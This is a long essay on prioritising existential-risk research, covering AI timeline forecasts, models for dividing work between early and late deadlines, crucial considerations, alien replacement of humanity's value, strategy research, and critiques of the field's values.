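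Ord thinks these effects are large. He finds it quite plausible that specific research now has less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that work on growth or course setting could produce ten times as much value. He doesn't derive either figure. Early research may address the wrong risk, take the wrong approach to the right one, duplicate what others would have done, or be far harder than it would be with later tools. If these four problems are independent and each has a 44% chance of making the research worthless, it keeps about a tenth of its value on average, close to Ord's first figure. Those odds are believable for a danger thirty years away, but less so for one five years away.

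Ord allows for exceptions. Some early research on a specific danger shows whether the danger is credible, or gives the subject enough academic standing to attract other researchers. Early research can also help a movement raise money and keep its members, which it will struggle to do if it stays abstract for too long. In these cases Ord values the research for its effects on course setting, self-improvement and growth. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum added that people who plan to do the research later may never do it, because movements disband and people lose interest.

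### How much depends on the date

Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. He based this on a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading researchers surveyed.

With less time, the case for general work weakens quickly. At 17% growth a year, an hour of recruiting becomes only about two hours after five years, and takes nearly fifteen years to become ten. A shorter wait also makes nearsightedness less of a problem, so specific research loses less of its value. Ord also recommended general work "over the next decade", which ended in 2024. Under his original plan, even someone who still expects human-level AI in 2040 or 2050 would be moving towards specific research by now.

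Some forecasts from 2026 are much earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, gives dates for an "automated coder", an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. Daniel Kokotajlo's median is mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's is mid-2030, compared with late 2029 and early 2032 three months before. They chose earlier dates partly because the length of the programming tasks that AI could complete seemed to be doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half as they had previously estimated.

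The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much more demanding milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI). To qualify, a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

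The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying the probabilities by 80% to account for this gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These results are approximate because the original figures are medians from separate questions. The chance that AGI has arrived therefore passes 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

An automated coder could arrive in 2028 and AGI in 2050, because AI could replace programmers long before it outperformed lawyers, managers and doctors at nearly everything they do on a computer. An automated coder would probably speed up AI research, but its arrival alone wouldn't show that AI had become an existential danger. Safety researchers may also have less time than the AGI date suggests, because a system could be dangerous while still worse than a good professional in many occupations.

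But definitions explain only part of the gap. Ord reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that can match or beat the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work is 2030, about twenty years before the panel's date for a similar milestone.

Ord's own forecast in *Broad Timelines* comes closest to a deadline for safety work. It is for "transformative AI", which doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if misaligned. His median arrival date is 2038, with an 80% chance of arrival between 3 and 100 years from now. The table shows what each median would mean for recruiting, again assuming growth of 17% a year.

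| Forecast | Event | Median | What an hour of recruiting in 2026 becomes by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | mid-2028 | 1.4 hours |
| Lifland | Automated coder | mid-2030 | 1.9 hours |
| Ord | Transformative AI | 2038 | 6.6 hours |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 43 hours |

Only the last of these dates gives recruiting the tenfold advantage that Ord described in 2014.

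Recent evidence suggests the panel's dates may be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with what happened over 18 months and finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less. The institute's own survey contains a small example. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success, but the evaluation organisation METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

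But Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such tests exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work. He reports that the length of real tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than the short forecasts implied. His evidence is directly relevant to the forecasts for an automated coder, since a company has to trust such a system with messy, unfinished work before it can dismiss its engineers.

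In an August update, the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts slightly. It also clarified that the forecasts now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government slowing it down. Anyone who expects such a slowdown should therefore plan for later dates.

### Preparing for a date nobody knows

Planning for a single median date would be a mistake when the forecasts are this far apart. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, asks how to divide work between scenarios where a danger arrives early and those where it arrives late. Only people working now can prepare for an early arrival, whereas many people will have time to prepare for a late one.

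In the first of his two models, the value of a little extra work on scenario X is proportional to

p(X) × n(X) ÷ r(X),

where p is the probability of facing that scenario, n is how well work done now fits the problem, and r is all the work people will have done on it by the time they need a solution. Dividing by r comes from the logarithmic returns that we used to rank AI and nuclear war, except that r now includes future work as well as current work. Cotton-Barratt thinks this rule suits problems whose difficulty is very uncertain.

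Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute to compare AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in 20 to 70 years. In their median estimates, the early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as the late one, and present work was 1.5 times as well suited to the early arrival. They also expected the late problem to receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these ratios gives 3.3, so by these estimates an extra year of work would do about three times as much good if aimed at the early arrival.

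His second model assumes that work attracts more work, so the total grows exponentially. Adding 1% to the total today keeps it 1% higher from then on, which is equally useful whenever the deadline comes. A year's work is then worth most on the problem that people have worked on least so far. The median estimate was that the late problem had received three times as much work as the early one. This gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the late problem was worth about one and a half times as much as work on the early one.

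Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models. The first model's result also ranges widely, from 0.12 using the lowest estimates to 153 using the highest.

The first model works for any number of dates. Suppose a danger could arrive in 5, 15 or 30 years, and people will do more work on it the longer they have.

| Deadline | Probability | Person-years of work done before it | Value of one more person-year now, in thousandths |
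|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.2 | 1,000 | 0.2 |
| 15 years | 0.4 | 6,000 | 0.067 |
| 30 years | 0.4 | 30,000 | 0.013 |

Each value is the probability divided by the number of person-years. The five-year deadline is the least likely, but work aimed at it is worth three times as much as work aimed at the 15-year deadline and fifteen times as much as work aimed at the 30-year one. If a project were equally useful for all three deadlines, about 71% of its value would come from the chance that the danger arrives in five years.

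Two readers of Ord's 2014 essay debated a similar point. One said that early researchers do a larger share of the total work. The other replied that early researchers take the easy parts and leave only harder ones for everybody else, which cancels the advantage. The reply is right when others have time to do the easy parts themselves, and the formula already allows for this by dividing by all the work done before the deadline. Someone who starts today on the 30-year problem gets credit for one person-year in 30,000, even if she is the first to work on it. With a five-year deadline, most of those other people never get the chance to do the easy parts.

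Cotton-Barratt thinks the model also applies to other existential risks, if p is the chance that humanity survives long enough to face the danger and then does face it. A one in five chance that some other disaster strikes before the 30-year deadline would lower the probability in the last row from 0.4 to 0.32, making preparation for the late date worth even less. If people are more uncertain about one problem's difficulty than another's, the formula needs a further correction, which is usually small. If one problem's difficulty could span six powers of ten and the other's three, the correction is at most a factor of two.

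### When early work is useless or too late

In the example, work aimed at each date is equally likely to be useful. Suppose instead that our researcher's project for the five-year deadline has only a one in four chance of helping. Its value falls from 0.2 to 0.05, which is less than the 0.067 for the 15-year problem, so she should work on the later problem. The early project is worth more only if it is more than a third as likely to help as the later one.

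Nearsightedness makes it easier for the early project to pass this test, because people can see a danger five years away more clearly than one fifteen or thirty years away. Ord and Cotton-Barratt therefore disagree less than they seem to. If specific research is worth ten times as much when done later, that is a good reason to wait when the danger is thirty years away, but waiting doesn't help when it is five years away.

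Serial depth has the opposite effect. If the project needs four consecutive 18-month stages, it will take six years and be worth nothing under a five-year deadline, however well the researcher plans it. She should then base her choice on the 15-year deadline. An early deadline therefore favours work that people can finish and use quickly.

The problem may also be too hard to solve in five years. The logarithmic rule assumes that nobody knows how hard the problem is, so even a modest amount of work has some chance of success. If experts knew that a solution would take at least 3,000 person-years, and only 1,000 were available before the early deadline, adding one more would achieve nothing by then. Cotton-Barratt advises modelling the difficulty directly when people know something about it.

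He also warns that his conclusions could change substantially if returns diminish at a different rate. Suppose the value of another person-year halves each time the total work quadruples. In the example, work for the five-year deadline would still be worth the most, but only about 1.2 times as much as work for the 15-year one. If returns didn't diminish at all, work for either later deadline would be worth twice as much as work for the early one, because each later deadline is twice as likely.

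The example so far compares only direct work on the problem. If our researcher instead spends a year recruiting, and this leads to fifteen extra person-years of work before the 30-year deadline, she does as much good as she would by spending the year on the early problem. Ord's figures for growth range from ten times the value to a hundred times the hours, so recruiting could be anywhere from slightly worse to much better. This fits Cotton-Barratt's conclusion that work on the late scenario is useful mainly for attracting more work. A researcher who expects to recruit nobody should give much more weight to the early deadline.

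### Spreading work over early and late dates

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that most people should spread their AI timelines over a wide range of dates instead of favoring short or long ones. Informed people disagree so much that a narrow forecast almost rules out the views of experts who may well be right. Many of those experts have wide ranges themselves. Kokotajlo, who is known for early forecasts, gives an 80% chance that AI will match top experts between 2027 and a date after 2050.

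Planning only for the most likely period can be a serious mistake. On Ord's reading, Kokotajlo's forecast gives a 28% chance of transformative AI in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. Someone who prepared only for the next term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong period.

Ord warns officials against two responses to this uncertainty. One is to pick whichever credible date they prefer, like a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it won't. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to be resolved, which probably won't happen until AI is already transforming the world and they have time only for crude responses.

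He recommends a portfolio in which some people prepare for an early arrival and others work on projects that take years to produce results. His examples of slow projects include founding a research field, training students, completing a PhD and writing a book.

Ord thinks a book needs about five years to have a real impact, including the time to plan, write and publish it and for people to absorb its ideas. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have had with no deadline. A project that pays off immediately would be the better choice only if it was worth more than that.

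If we use Kokotajlo's median forecast of 2030 for the arrival of AI, a book begun in 2026 would keep somewhat less than half its value. To be the better choice, it would have to be more than twice as good as the quick project. That isn't unusual, since people's best projects are often several times better than their second best. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that AI arrives first.

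Counting only the chance of finishing in time slightly overstates the value of slow projects. Ord adds that safety and governance work is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes direct work now more valuable. This increase is sometimes larger than the value a slow project loses because it might finish too late.

People planning for transformative AI to arrive late also have to allow for a different world. Ord imagines it arriving in 2035, when the United States would be in its third presidential term from now, other companies might lead, and AI might already have caused mass unemployment. He would therefore put less effort into plans that depend on who runs today's governments and companies. This is another example of nearsightedness, and it favours slow projects whose results people could use in many political situations.

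How much more anyone should prepare for an early arrival depends on how many people are already doing so. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt suspected that too few were. He thought people would hesitate to spend twenty years on something with a 1% chance of happening, because they would almost certainly look foolish afterwards. By 2026, Ord thought that governments and academics were still doing too little, but that AI safety professionals were already hedging strongly and might even be betting on an early date.

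In the earlier example, each additional person-year spent preparing for the five-year deadline adds less than the one before. Once the expected total reaches 3,000 person-years, another person-year is worth 0.067 thousandths, the same as for the 15-year deadline. From then on, new work should be split two to one between the 15-year and five-year deadlines. Direct work on the 30-year deadline still wouldn't be worth starting, so the case for preparing now for such a late date rests on recruiting, training and other projects that make later work more productive.

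The blogger thezvi sets a stricter standard in *Quickly, There's No Time*. A good plan must allow for superintelligence in 2027 and have a fallback if it takes longer. That is sensible for a government, which has to protect people in either case, but if every researcher followed it, nobody would start a book that takes five years to write.

Individual researchers can specialise because others will cover the remaining dates. Someone who can finish a useful safety test within a year has little reason to abandon it for a slow project. Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to start the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Someone with that kind of opportunity gives up far more than most people by switching to projects that finish next year.

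## The argument for settling frameworks first

A researcher who works towards the wrong goal can meet her deadline and still waste her time, or even do harm. Several writers conclude that people should examine their frameworks before they go deeper into particular threats, though they disagree about which part needs examining.

### Ideas that reverse a plan

In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) imagines someone crossing a forest with a map and compass. She takes careful bearings and works out how much water she can pour away to lighten her load. Then she notices that the magnet in her compass has come loose, so the needle could be pointing anywhere and more careful bearings won't help her.

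The loose magnet is an example of what Bostrom calls a crucial consideration, an idea or fact that would radically change the expected value of pursuing some high-level goal. The argument for looking for such ideas first is that improving a plan helps only if the plan is headed in the right direction.

Suppose a funder supports a programme that has a 90% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 10% chance of doing 100 units of harm because of something nobody has noticed. Its expected value is 80 units. If she could find out before starting whether it was harmful, she would cancel it if it was, and the expected value would rise to 90, so finding out is worth 10 units. Making the programme 10% more effective would add only 8, because it would also make any harm 10% worse. Finding out is worth 20 units if she can do the opposite when the programme turns out to be harmful, such as slowing a technology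 down instead of speeding it up.

But the research may not find the answer. If a year of work has a one in ten chance of finding it, that year is worth 1 or 2 units, and the researcher should spend it making the programme 10% more effective instead. Crucial considerations deserve priority only where people have a decent chance of discovering them.

They also tend to come in series. Bostrom's main example is whether to give extra funding to nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and machines at the scale of molecules. Each row of the table adds a consideration.

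| Consideration | Extra funding? |
|---|---|
| It could improve medicine, manufacturing and clean energy | Yes |
| Armies or terrorists could use it to make new weapons of mass destruction | No |
| Somebody will develop it anyway, and it had better be responsible people | Yes |
| Responsible people are already ahead, so more money only leaves less time to prepare | No |
| Nobody prepares seriously until a big project begins, and a project that begins earlier takes longer | Yes |
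| Superintelligence or worldwide surveillance could control the danger if it came first | No |
| Opposing the funding would alienate scientists whose help is needed with safeguards | Don't oppose it, but work with the scientists |

Bostrom calls such a sequence a deliberation ladder. He gives another about whether to vote. One vote almost never decides an election, but the result affects millions of people, so even a tiny chance of deciding it may justify voting. But if the election is close, about half the voters back each candidate, so either the candidates are equally good or voters are bad at judging them. Thinking that you judge better than most voters doesn't settle the matter, since most voters think this about themselves.

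He sees no reason to think that either ladder ends where he ran out of ideas. This weakens the argument for looking for crucial considerations, because finding one may not bring you much closer to the right answer. Suppose three remain undiscovered, and each has a 30% chance of reversing whatever people believe by then. Acting in the right direction does 100 units of good, and acting in the wrong direction does 100 units of harm. Today's conclusion is right if none or exactly two of the three cause a reversal, which has a probability of 53%, so acting on it is worth about 6 units. Finding the first consideration raises this to 16, finding the second raises it to 40, and finding the third raises it to 100. The first discovery therefore adds about 10 units, while the last adds 60. A researcher who expects to find only one before she runs out of time should value her work at about 10 units.

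Bostrom advises people to avoid irreversible actions, to pay for more analysis, and to change their plans less than a striking new argument seems to require, since another may soon follow. He also wants society to get better at deliberating about such questions. But one of his suggestions weighs against framework research. Someone whose reasoning about the far future keeps reversing could give more weight to nearer and more ordinary goals until it settles down.

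He offers several explanations for why the reasoning reverses so often. Nobody has experience of steering a civilisation over billions of years, whereas billions of people have tried to live a good ordinary life and learned from the results. The goal may be unclear, since it is hard to say what maximising well-being means if the universe is infinite. People may also have only recently acquired the tools for thinking about such questions, in which case early discoveries will come quickly and later ones more slowly.

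As a practical starting point, Bostrom suggests working out the "sign" of broad trends, meaning whether we want more or less of them. In 2014 he guessed that we want slower progress in computer hardware, because faster computers would leave less time to prepare for advanced AI and would let people build it with less understanding. He couldn't tell whether faster economic growth was good. He leaned towards preventing small and medium-sized catastrophes, but was unsure because such catastrophes might lead people to guard better against larger ones.

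A trend is a useful guide only if people can tell which actions increase it and are fairly sure they want more of it. Expected value doesn't meet the first condition, because people can't easily see how an action affects it. The number of people in a lecture room is easy to count, but it doesn't meet the second condition because it is hard to say whether more would be better.

Bostrom at first leaves aside how much anyone could influence these trends. This makes sense as a way to get an overview, but an answer that changes no decision is worth nothing, however surprising it is. He imagines a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list and saves everyone a little time. The list's main long-term effect might be to bring dangerous AI very slightly closer, so it may have made the world worse. Even if that is right, it's hard to think of a department that would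 give up its mailing list as a result.

### If other civilisations would take our place

According to the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis, if humanity dies out, alien civilisations will eventually settle most of the stars and planets that our descendants would have settled, and create about as much value there as we would have. If true, this would be a crucial consideration for people who work on preventing extinction to protect the far future, because they usually assume that nobody else would use those stars and planets.

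*Other Civilizations Would Claim 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, part of a series of posts about the hypothesis, gives a best guess that aliens would claim over 84% of the resources. The series also guesses that they would create 90% as much value as we would from each unit of resources. Multiplying the two suggests that aliens would replace about 75% of the value we would have created. Extinction would then destroy only a quarter of the long-term value that people usually assume it would, so V, the value at stake in the formula we used to rank risks, would fall by three-quarters.

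To see how this affects priorities, suppose people have an even chance of aligning advanced AI. If they succeed, a civilisation from Earth will certainly spread through space. If they fail, there is an even chance that a misaligned AI will do so instead. In the series, a well-aligned spacefaring civilisation has a value of 1 and a misaligned one has a value of 0. A spacefaring civilisation from Earth has a two-thirds chance of being aligned, so its expected value is 0.67. If Earth produces none, aliens create 75% of that value, or 0.5.

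The value of each kind of work is the value of the outcome it produces minus that of the outcome it replaces. Preventing a nuclear war or plague from causing extinction replaces an alien civilisation worth 0.5 with an average civilisation worth 0.67, a gain of 0.17. Without aliens, the gain would be 0.67. The table shows the same calculation for the other agendas in the series.

| Agenda | Gain if nobody would replace us | Gain if others would replace 75% |
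|---|---|---|
| Make it likelier that a spacefaring civilisation from Earth is aligned | 1 | 1 |
| Current AI safety work, treated as half alignment and half extinction prevention | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Prevent extinction from nuclear or biological weapons | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Stop a misaligned AI from spreading through space | 0 | 0.5 |

The last agenda is worthless if nobody else would use the resources, because a misaligned civilisation and an empty universe are both worth 0. If aliens would use them, it gains three times as much as preventing extinction. Alignment-focused work ranks first in both columns. Knowing whether aliens would use the resources is therefore worth nothing to someone who already planned to do that work, but it could decide a funder's choice between the bottom two rows.

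The order of those two rows doesn't depend on the exact 75%. Stopping a misaligned AI from spreading gains more than preventing extinction as long as aliens would replace more than half of the value, whatever the chance of alignment. So it matters whether the inputs could plausibly be wrong enough to bring the 75% below half.

The 84% comes from measuring areas on a published graph of simulations from 2022. A more conservative study from 2019 gives 64%, which lowers the 75% to about 58%. Some stars would also burn out before aliens reached them, which reduces the 84% to about 79%. On the other hand, Earth will stay habitable for another one or two billion years, so a different intelligent species could evolve here after us and settle space itself. None of these corrections reverses the order.

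How we settle a dispute in decision theory can reverse this conclusion, however. Under causal decision theory, you count only what your choice causes, while under evidential decision theory you also count what it is evidence for. If the universe is vast enough to contain exact copies of you, your choice is evidence that they are making the same one. Evidential decision theory therefore gives more weight to possible universes with many civilisations, because they contain more copies of you. Causal decision theory gives the most weight to universes where humanity would be nearly alone, since our descendants would get the most resources there. But in those universes nobody would replace us. On purely causal assumptions, the 84% falls below 50%, or below 1% using the older study, and preventing extinction ranks higher again.

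The 90% is even less secure. According to *The Convergent Path to the Stars*, we know so little about what makes one spacefaring civilisation better than another that we should assume ours would be about average unless we find that humanity is very unusual. This is an argument from ignorance, since nobody has observed another civilisation. In the series, alien civilisations might create anything from a quarter as much value as ours to twice as much, a range too wide to settle even whether survival is better than extinction. At the low end, aliens would replace only 21% of what we lost. At the high end, they would replace 168%, and preventing extinction would do harm on this calculation.

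One critic objected that people alive today can influence what humanity does in space but not what aliens do. The reply was that the hypothesis compares how good human and alien civilisations would be on average, not how much we can improve them. The objection still has some force if we judge civilisations by our own values, because our descendants are more likely than aliens to share them.

The calculation also leaves out everyone who would be killed. Someone who agrees with Narveson that the missing future lives don't count against extinction can ignore the hypothesis, since she wants to prevent a plague because it would kill people who already exist.

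Other framework arguments need fewer assumptions about the universe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* questions whether people should care only about "drastic" losses of humanity's potential. Smaller improvements could matter more if they last, for instance because institutions become effectively permanent within our lifetimes. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving and would then achieve half of what it could. One more percentage point of survival adds 0.5% of humanity's potential, while one more percentage point of achievement adds 0.9%. If the two are equally easy to bring about, increasing achievement does more good, but a list of existential risks would not include it.

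### Strategy before tactics

Rozendal and colleagues think that people trying to reduce existential risk have a goal without a good plan for reaching it, though they don't expect any single idea to overturn everything. They recommend strategy research, which they define as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal."

Strategy research comes between values research and tactics research. Values researchers might conclude that we should minimise existential risk. Strategy researchers would then ask how to divide money and people among the risks, given how large each risk is and when it is likely to occur. If their plan included easing competition over advanced AI, tactics researchers would ask how to build trust between the American and Chinese governments.

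Two other kinds of research support all three levels. Informing research finds out what the world is like, including how large each risk is. Improvement research provides better methods, such as an account of how far moral philosophers should rely on intuition. Rozendal and colleagues give the example of someone who hears about a better way to write genes. Without a strategy, she can't tell whether she should change what she does in response.

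They expect the total value of the work at each level to follow an S-shaped curve. Progress is slow at first because questions at the level above are still open and the problems are tangled and vague. It speeds up as researchers learn which questions matter and each result suggests several more. Eventually it slows again, when the remaining questions are very hard, need information that nobody has, or belong to the level below. By then work at the lower level has got past its slow start, and an extra year of work is worth more there.

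They derive from this the rule to "do research at the highest level that is most sensitive to new information." They believe strategy is now that level, because values are clear enough and strategy is still unclear. They also argue that mistakes in strategy research do less harm than mistakes in action, because people have more chances to correct them before anyone acts.

The curves are a hypothesis. Rozendal and colleagues drew them from general reasoning about constraints and feedback and did not fit them to the history of any field. They also had a stake in the conclusion, since they were founding Convergence to do strategy research and asked donors to fund such organisations.

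Even if the curves have the right shape, they are hard to use. On the standard S-shaped curve, the logistic, the value of the next piece of work is proportional to the share already done multiplied by the share still to do. This product is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475, when a field is 5% complete, 0.25 when it is half complete, and 0.0475 again when it is 95% complete. So a researcher who sees slow progress can't tell from that alone whether her field is about to speed up or is nearly finished.

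Rozendal and colleagues had more or less this disagreement with a commenter called Max. They were optimistic because earlier research had produced ideas that changed people's priorities, such as the realisation that AI and synthetic biology might be existential risks. Max thought many more crucial considerations existed, but that researchers had already found nearly all the ones they could reliably find this way. Max added that Convergence could disprove this by producing valuable strategy research within a few years. The Existence Neutrality Hypothesis is a later candidate for the kind of discovery Max doubted, but it is a poor counterexample as long as its conclusion depends on which decision theory you accept.

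Rozendal and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their argument. Strategy research takes time to affect what people do, so the nearer the danger is, the stronger the case for acting on the best current guess. In 2019 they were reluctant to plan for short timelines, which is harder to defend now that some forecasters expect automated coders by 2028 or 2030. They also accept that it may be better to persuade powerful people to use what researchers already know than to learn more. And when a government is about to pass a bad law that would be hard to repeal, there isn't time to complete a strategy first.

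They don't want everyone to do strategy research, either. Some tactical findings would be useful under almost any plan, and a field that has already trained people in tactics can act sooner once the strategy is clear.

The rule depends most on the belief that further thought about values is unlikely to change the goal. Someone who doubts this should, by the same rule, study values instead.

### Values inside the definitions

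Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue in *Democratising Risk* that existential risk researchers settled the field's values long ago without saying so, by building them into its definitions and methods.

Cremer and Kemp call the dominant framework the "techno-utopian approach" and describe it as a combination of three beliefs. Transhumanism is the view that it would be good to go beyond human biology, for example through much longer lives or greater intelligence. Total utilitarianism is the view that we should add as much well-being to the universe as we can. Strong longtermism is the view that, at least in some situations, we should choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future. Cremer and Kemp accept that researchers differ in how much of this they believe, but find elements of it in nearly all of the field's best-known books.

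The definition of "existential risk" shows how such beliefs can affect a ranking. Bostrom counted a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest physically possible control over nature, as an existential catastrophe. On that definition, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technical progress would be in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Someone who values equality or freedom more than technology might think that such a society had done very well. That person and Bostrom would disagree about which risks are existential even if they agreed on every probability.

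Ord's definition looks more neutral because it refers only to the loss of humanity's long-term potential. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then spend a long time reflecting on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that this gets the order wrong, because we can't identify every threat to our potential until we know what that potential is. They accept that nearly everyone would want to avoid some outcomes, including extinction. Their objection is therefore stronger against a ranking that includes dystopias and stagnation than against one that includes only extinction.

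Cremer and Kemp find further assumptions in the field's methods. Researchers often separate direct risks, which could cause a catastrophe by themselves, from "risk factors", which make other dangers worse. To classify a danger as a direct risk, you need a story about how it could kill everyone or ruin the future. Cremer and Kemp think this favours AI, which people can speculate about freely, over climate change, on which there is far more data. (They were writing in 2021, when there was much less evidence about advanced AI.) They would assess how much each danger adds to the overall chance of extinction, including through its effects on other dangers.

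One of their examples is a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If a war or an eruption stopped the spraying for long enough, the warming it had been masking would arrive quickly, on top of the first disaster. A ranking with one row per hazard would probably miss this, because the plan might not look like a global threat by itself.

Superforecasters ranked AI first among extinction risks but nuclear weapons first among risks of lesser catastrophes. A researcher who starts from a ranking of extinction risks has therefore already made a moral choice, perhaps without noticing.

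Cremer and Kemp's main remedy is to split the subject into four.

| Area | What researchers would ask |
|---|---|
| Extinction ethics | Would human extinction be bad, and why? |
| Existential ethics | Which kinds of society and which futures are better or worse? |
| Catastrophic risk | What could cause a global catastrophe, and how likely is it? |
| Extinction risk | What could make human extinction more likely, and by how much? |

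People could then study the last two scientifically without having to agree on the first two. Cremer and Kemp don't claim that this would remove all values from risk analysis. They want researchers to state their assumptions openly and to distinguish dangers that would threaten almost anyone's idea of a good future from those that would threaten only a particular one.

The 2021 paper also makes three broader proposals, which Cremer and Kemp (2024) repeat in a book-chapter version, *Democratising Risk*. They say the field should learn from newer methods of risk assessment, such as those in climate science; bring in a wider range of approaches; and make its judgements more democratic, because a small group of people shouldn't decide which risks everyone else has to run. As evidence that this group is unusual, they cite a survey in which less than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism,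 the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and another in which 90% of the members of a transhumanist association who responded were male.

Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that being unusual doesn't make a view false. They argue that nobody knows which moral view is right, so it is dangerous for a whole field to rely on one that few people hold.

When Cremer announced the paper in a forum post, also called *Democratising Risk*, some readers replied that it covered too much ground with too little argument. One complained that it often asserted there was a case against the techno-utopian approach, with only a citation or two as support, and ignored the answers of the approach's defenders. For example, Cremer and Kemp said it was unclear why speeding up safe technologies and slowing down dangerous ones would work better than banning the dangerous ones, but the reader thought defenders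 had already explained this.

Another reader responded to Cremer and Kemp's remark that people with different values might not abhor a long-term future without industry. This reader assumed that almost half of all children would die in such a future, which would make it abhorrent on nearly any view. Others replied that Cremer and Kemp were showing how values affect judgements of risk, and didn't need to refute the techno-utopian approach to do that.

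This defence works for the definitions but not for the policies. You can show that "technological maturity" depends on a moral view without proving the view wrong. But whether a ban would work better than careful timing is a question of fact, and needs evidence. Cremer and Kemp offer some evidence from a 1976 agreement between countries not to use weather modification as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed research on it.

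The example also bears on Bostrom's nanotechnology ladder. The third step assumes someone will develop the technology whatever we do, and the sixth assumes we can choose only the order in which dangerous technologies arrive. If a ban could work, both steps fail and the second regains much of its force. Research on when countries have managed to give up a useful technology might therefore do more to settle the matter than adding an eighth step.

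One objection to the democratic proposals, also in the thread, is that future generations can't vote or sit on a citizens' panel. If their interests matter as much as ours, a decision by people alive today leaves out most of those it affects. Asking the living is therefore not morally neutral, although they can consider their descendants when they deliberate. Future people would also have no vote if a few philosophers decided.

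Cremer says in the post that some senior scholars tried to stop the paper from being published, mainly because they feared offending funders. Several grantmakers replied that they welcomed the criticism and wouldn't hold it against anyone. Their replies don't show whether the fear was justified, but fear alone could stop researchers from questioning the framework their funders accept.

### How far the arguments agree

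Bostrom, Rozendal and colleagues, and Cremer and Kemp all start from the fact that one assumption can guide many later decisions. Better work on particular threats won't correct a wrong assumption, because the assumption determined which threats people chose to study.

These researchers disagree about how to handle ethics. Bostrom thinks a moral question can be decisive. He points out that if insects are sentient, the effects of our policies on them might outweigh the effects on humans because there are so many insects. Rozendal and colleagues treat values as settled enough to move on from. Cremer and Kemp consider values far from settled, but would separate much of the debate about them from the study of catastrophe, so that a scientist can estimate the chance of a plague without a theory of what makes the future valuable.

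The conflict here is smaller than it seems, because a scientist making an estimate and a funder dividing a budget are answering different questions. A virologist can estimate how fast a disease would spread without knowing whether aliens would replace us, but a funder who cares about the far future needs at least to guess whether they would before deciding how much to spend on the virologist's work.

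A researcher choosing between two projects can't neatly separate the scientific questions from the ethical ones. Suppose she could estimate either how many people a plague would kill or whether the survivors could ever rebuild civilisation. Both are scientific questions, and under Cremer and Kemp's division she can study either without doing any ethics. But which she should study first depends on what she values. She should probably estimate the deaths if she cares mainly about people alive now, and the chance of recovery if she cares mainly about the far future.

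Bostrom would also settle her doubts about values differently from Cremer and Kemp. He suggests imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has seats in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true. If she is 60% confident in total utilitarianism, its delegates get 60 of the 100 seats. Cremer and Kemp would consult actual people. If only a tenth of the public are total utilitarians, a representative panel of 100 would include about ten of them, and they would have to persuade at least 41 others before she could count on a majority for studying the recovery.

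## The argument for starting with concrete threats

A researcher may be able to decide whether to work on plagues without first settling questions about values. If she should take the same action under every plausible moral view, finding out which view is right won't change her decision. She does need a view about values to choose between estimating a plague's death toll and estimating the survivors' chances of recovery.

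### A case that doesn't depend on future generations

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this reasoning to public spending. They argue that the US government should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all.

A global catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Estimates drawn mainly from Ord put the risk over the next century at 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. The total is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade. On these figures, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

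Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. The items they price add up to about $320 billion. Roughly $300 billion of this is for biological defences, including vaccines prepared in advance and a network that monitors waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. They would spend up to $10 billion each on nuclear risk and AI.

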